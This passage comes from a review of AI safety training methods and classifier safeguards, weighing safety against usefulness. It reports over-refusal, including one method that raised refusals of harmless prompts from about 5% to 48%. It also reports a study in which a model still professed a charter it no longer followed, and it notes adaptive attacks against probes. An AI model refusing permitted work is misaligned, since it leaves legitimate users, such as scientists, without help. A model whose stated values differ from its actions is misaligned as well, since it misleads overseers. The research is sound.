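The same training also includes mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. If a safety step would harm reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part. It leaves other safety steps unchanged, whereas Sun and colleagues' method also removes changes that would have improved general ability. Only some of the rewards have an objective check, such as whether a program passes its tests, although the researchers call them all "verifiable". The safety rewards are GPT-4o's judgments, based on guidelines written for each prompt.

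The table shows results for models with about 7 billion parameters. Each score is an average over several tests, and higher is better. The tests differ between methods, so scores are comparable only between versions of the same model.

| Method and model | Version | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten data, s1.1-7B | before safety training | 38.3 | 57.8 |
| | trained on original data | 99.5 | 18.5 |
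| | trained on rewritten data | 96.3 | 48.7 |
| Corrected steps, Qwen2.5-7B | before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| | ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| | with corrected steps | 87.8 | 55.0 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | before safety training | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| | reinforcement learning with one safety reward | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| | SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |

Each method avoids roughly 60% to 80% of the loss in general ability and lowers safety scores by at most about three points. The alignment tax therefore depends heavily on the method used, at least for small models.

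Rewriting the data helped less with other safety datasets. It raised general ability by 21.2 points with one and by only 3.4 with another, and in both cases the model still scored at least 13 points lower than before safety training. The same paper reports that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, but adding more of the original data made its reasoning worse. Some of the lost ability in such experiments may come from using far more safety data than the model needs.

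Most of the recovery with Sun and colleagues' method was in following instructions, where the score returned almost to its original level (64.0, compared with 51.9 after ordinary safety training). Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, were slightly lower with the method than without it. The paper's headline measure, which rises from 34.0 to 42.7, is misleading because it averages percentage changes. About 86% of the rise comes from a single test of factual questions, on which the model went from 0.5% correct to 3.0%. The simple averages in the table are a fairer summary, and they show a similar benefit for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 1.4 points of general ability instead of 6.3, with no loss of average safety.

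Sun and colleagues also tried mixing general examples into the safety data, much as OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training. With this method, the Qwen model averaged 73.7 for safety and 54.1 for general ability, both lower than with corrected steps. In one comparison, training with mixed data also took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for corrected steps and 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training.

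SAVeR² nearly eliminates the alignment tax but makes the model refuse far more harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that look dangerous before safety training, and the version in the table refused 47.7%. The general-ability scores in the table don't show this loss of usefulness. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered the refusal rate to 22.3%, but safety fell by about three points on the two tests reported.

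### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also try to influence a model's behavior before post-training begins. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes AI going wrong. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one version, about 1% of the training text consisted of AI-written documents, such as news stories and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well.

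They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI's own goals. The model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On scenarios that had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the two rates only to 31% and 22%. The benefit of the documents persisted after post-training. When both models had a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, their rates on the main scenarios were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

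Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers included the documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them only in the last tenth. Adding them late kept most of the safety benefit. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much of a two-point difference is due to chance. In the safety test, the models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well as an agent during a long task.

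Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a late-stage version of this idea more rigorously, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They trained models on documents about fictional dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a fair-trade charter instead of maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

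The models also learned only weakly from descriptions alone. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter, compared with 19% if it hadn't.

These findings are compatible with those of *Alignment Pretraining*. Most of its post-training data was general material such as science and ordinary chat, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, so little of the data probably conflicted with the added documents. Leading developers also use post-training methods that the study left out, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and their post-training may well reward some behavior that conflicts with the intended values. Alignment pretraining therefore looks like an inexpensive supplement to careful post-training, but it can't make up for post-training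 that teaches the wrong behavior.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers can leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. This has no alignment tax, because the model's abilities stay the same. However, the classifier requires extra computing and blocks some harmless requests.

Anthropic's 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper design from the same company. It screens every conversation with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe adds almost nothing to computing costs and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05% of requests.

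| System | Computing cost relative to previous generation | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier followed by a larger one | 28% | 0.036% |
| A probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new system's main gain is that it adds about 0.8% to the computation needed to run the model, assuming the previous generation still added 23%. It refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate designs did. Professional testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, testers would find at most one by chance about 12% of the time, so the new system is probably at least as robust, but the test doesn't prove it is more robust.

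An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so false alarms will fall mostly on scientists. If biologists and chemists sent 0.5% of requests and received every refusal, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 10% for them.

Google DeepMind uses a similar design against cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble those of security professionals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a probe to classify the clear cases and send the remaining 8% or so of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since added such probes to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge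 that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

Classifiers can reduce usefulness much more when a developer tunes them cautiously. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which hand some requests to a less capable model, although according to paddo the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This could be far more disruptive than a refusal rate of 0.05%, although sessions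 and single requests aren't directly comparable.

### Tiered access

A developer can also vary safeguards by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this approach for its newest models. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through a verification program.

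The same set of weights therefore appears at two points on a plot of safety against usefulness. Mythos is more useful to a security researcher, but Fable blocks more dangerous requests, so neither is better on both measures. If capability were measured with the safeguards off, the two would score the same. A study that includes only one of them will be wrong about what Anthropic offers some of its customers.

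Harmful compliance rates also mean something different for verified users, who should send far fewer harmful requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 from the public is malicious, compared with one in 100,000 from verified users. If the public version fulfills 5% of malicious requests and the verified version fulfills 80%, then

public: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50

verified: 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.80 = 8

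harmful answers per million requests. The verified version looks much less safe on a benchmark but does less harm per request in use. Verification gives the developer information that no classifier could get from the request alone, so it can improve the trade-off even if the model gets no better at recognizing harmful requests.

The benefit of tiered access depends on how reliable the verification is, and it goes only to users who qualify. A student or independent researcher with a legitimate question may still get the restricted version. Tiered access also requires the developer to control access to the model, so it doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

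### Which gains have reached released models

The safeguards outside the model have the best evidence from real use. Anthropic measured its new classifier system on real traffic, and Google has put its probes into a public product. Tiered access is also in use and gives verified users a less restricted model, but its effect on misuse is harder to measure. Safe completion also has good evidence. In both the controlled experiment and the comparison of released models, answers were more helpful without an overall loss of safety. But OpenAI ran both studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

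The evidence for methods that reduce the loss of usefulness comes mostly from small models, but the developers of SAVeR² also applied it to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On a test of reasoning models, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and a score for the safety of the reasoning behind them rose from 38.0 to 73.0. The model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This suggests that the method can work on a very large model, but one knowledge test can't rule out losses in coding or other skills. The modified model is also a research version, not DeepSeek's own product.

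Alignment pretraining has the weakest evidence of a benefit for released models. The experiment with large gains used models far behind the frontier, and in tests on larger models, a little conflicting data could undo the effect. Baines and colleagues caution that leading companies may use different methods from theirs, and say that more openness about those methods would help resolve the question.
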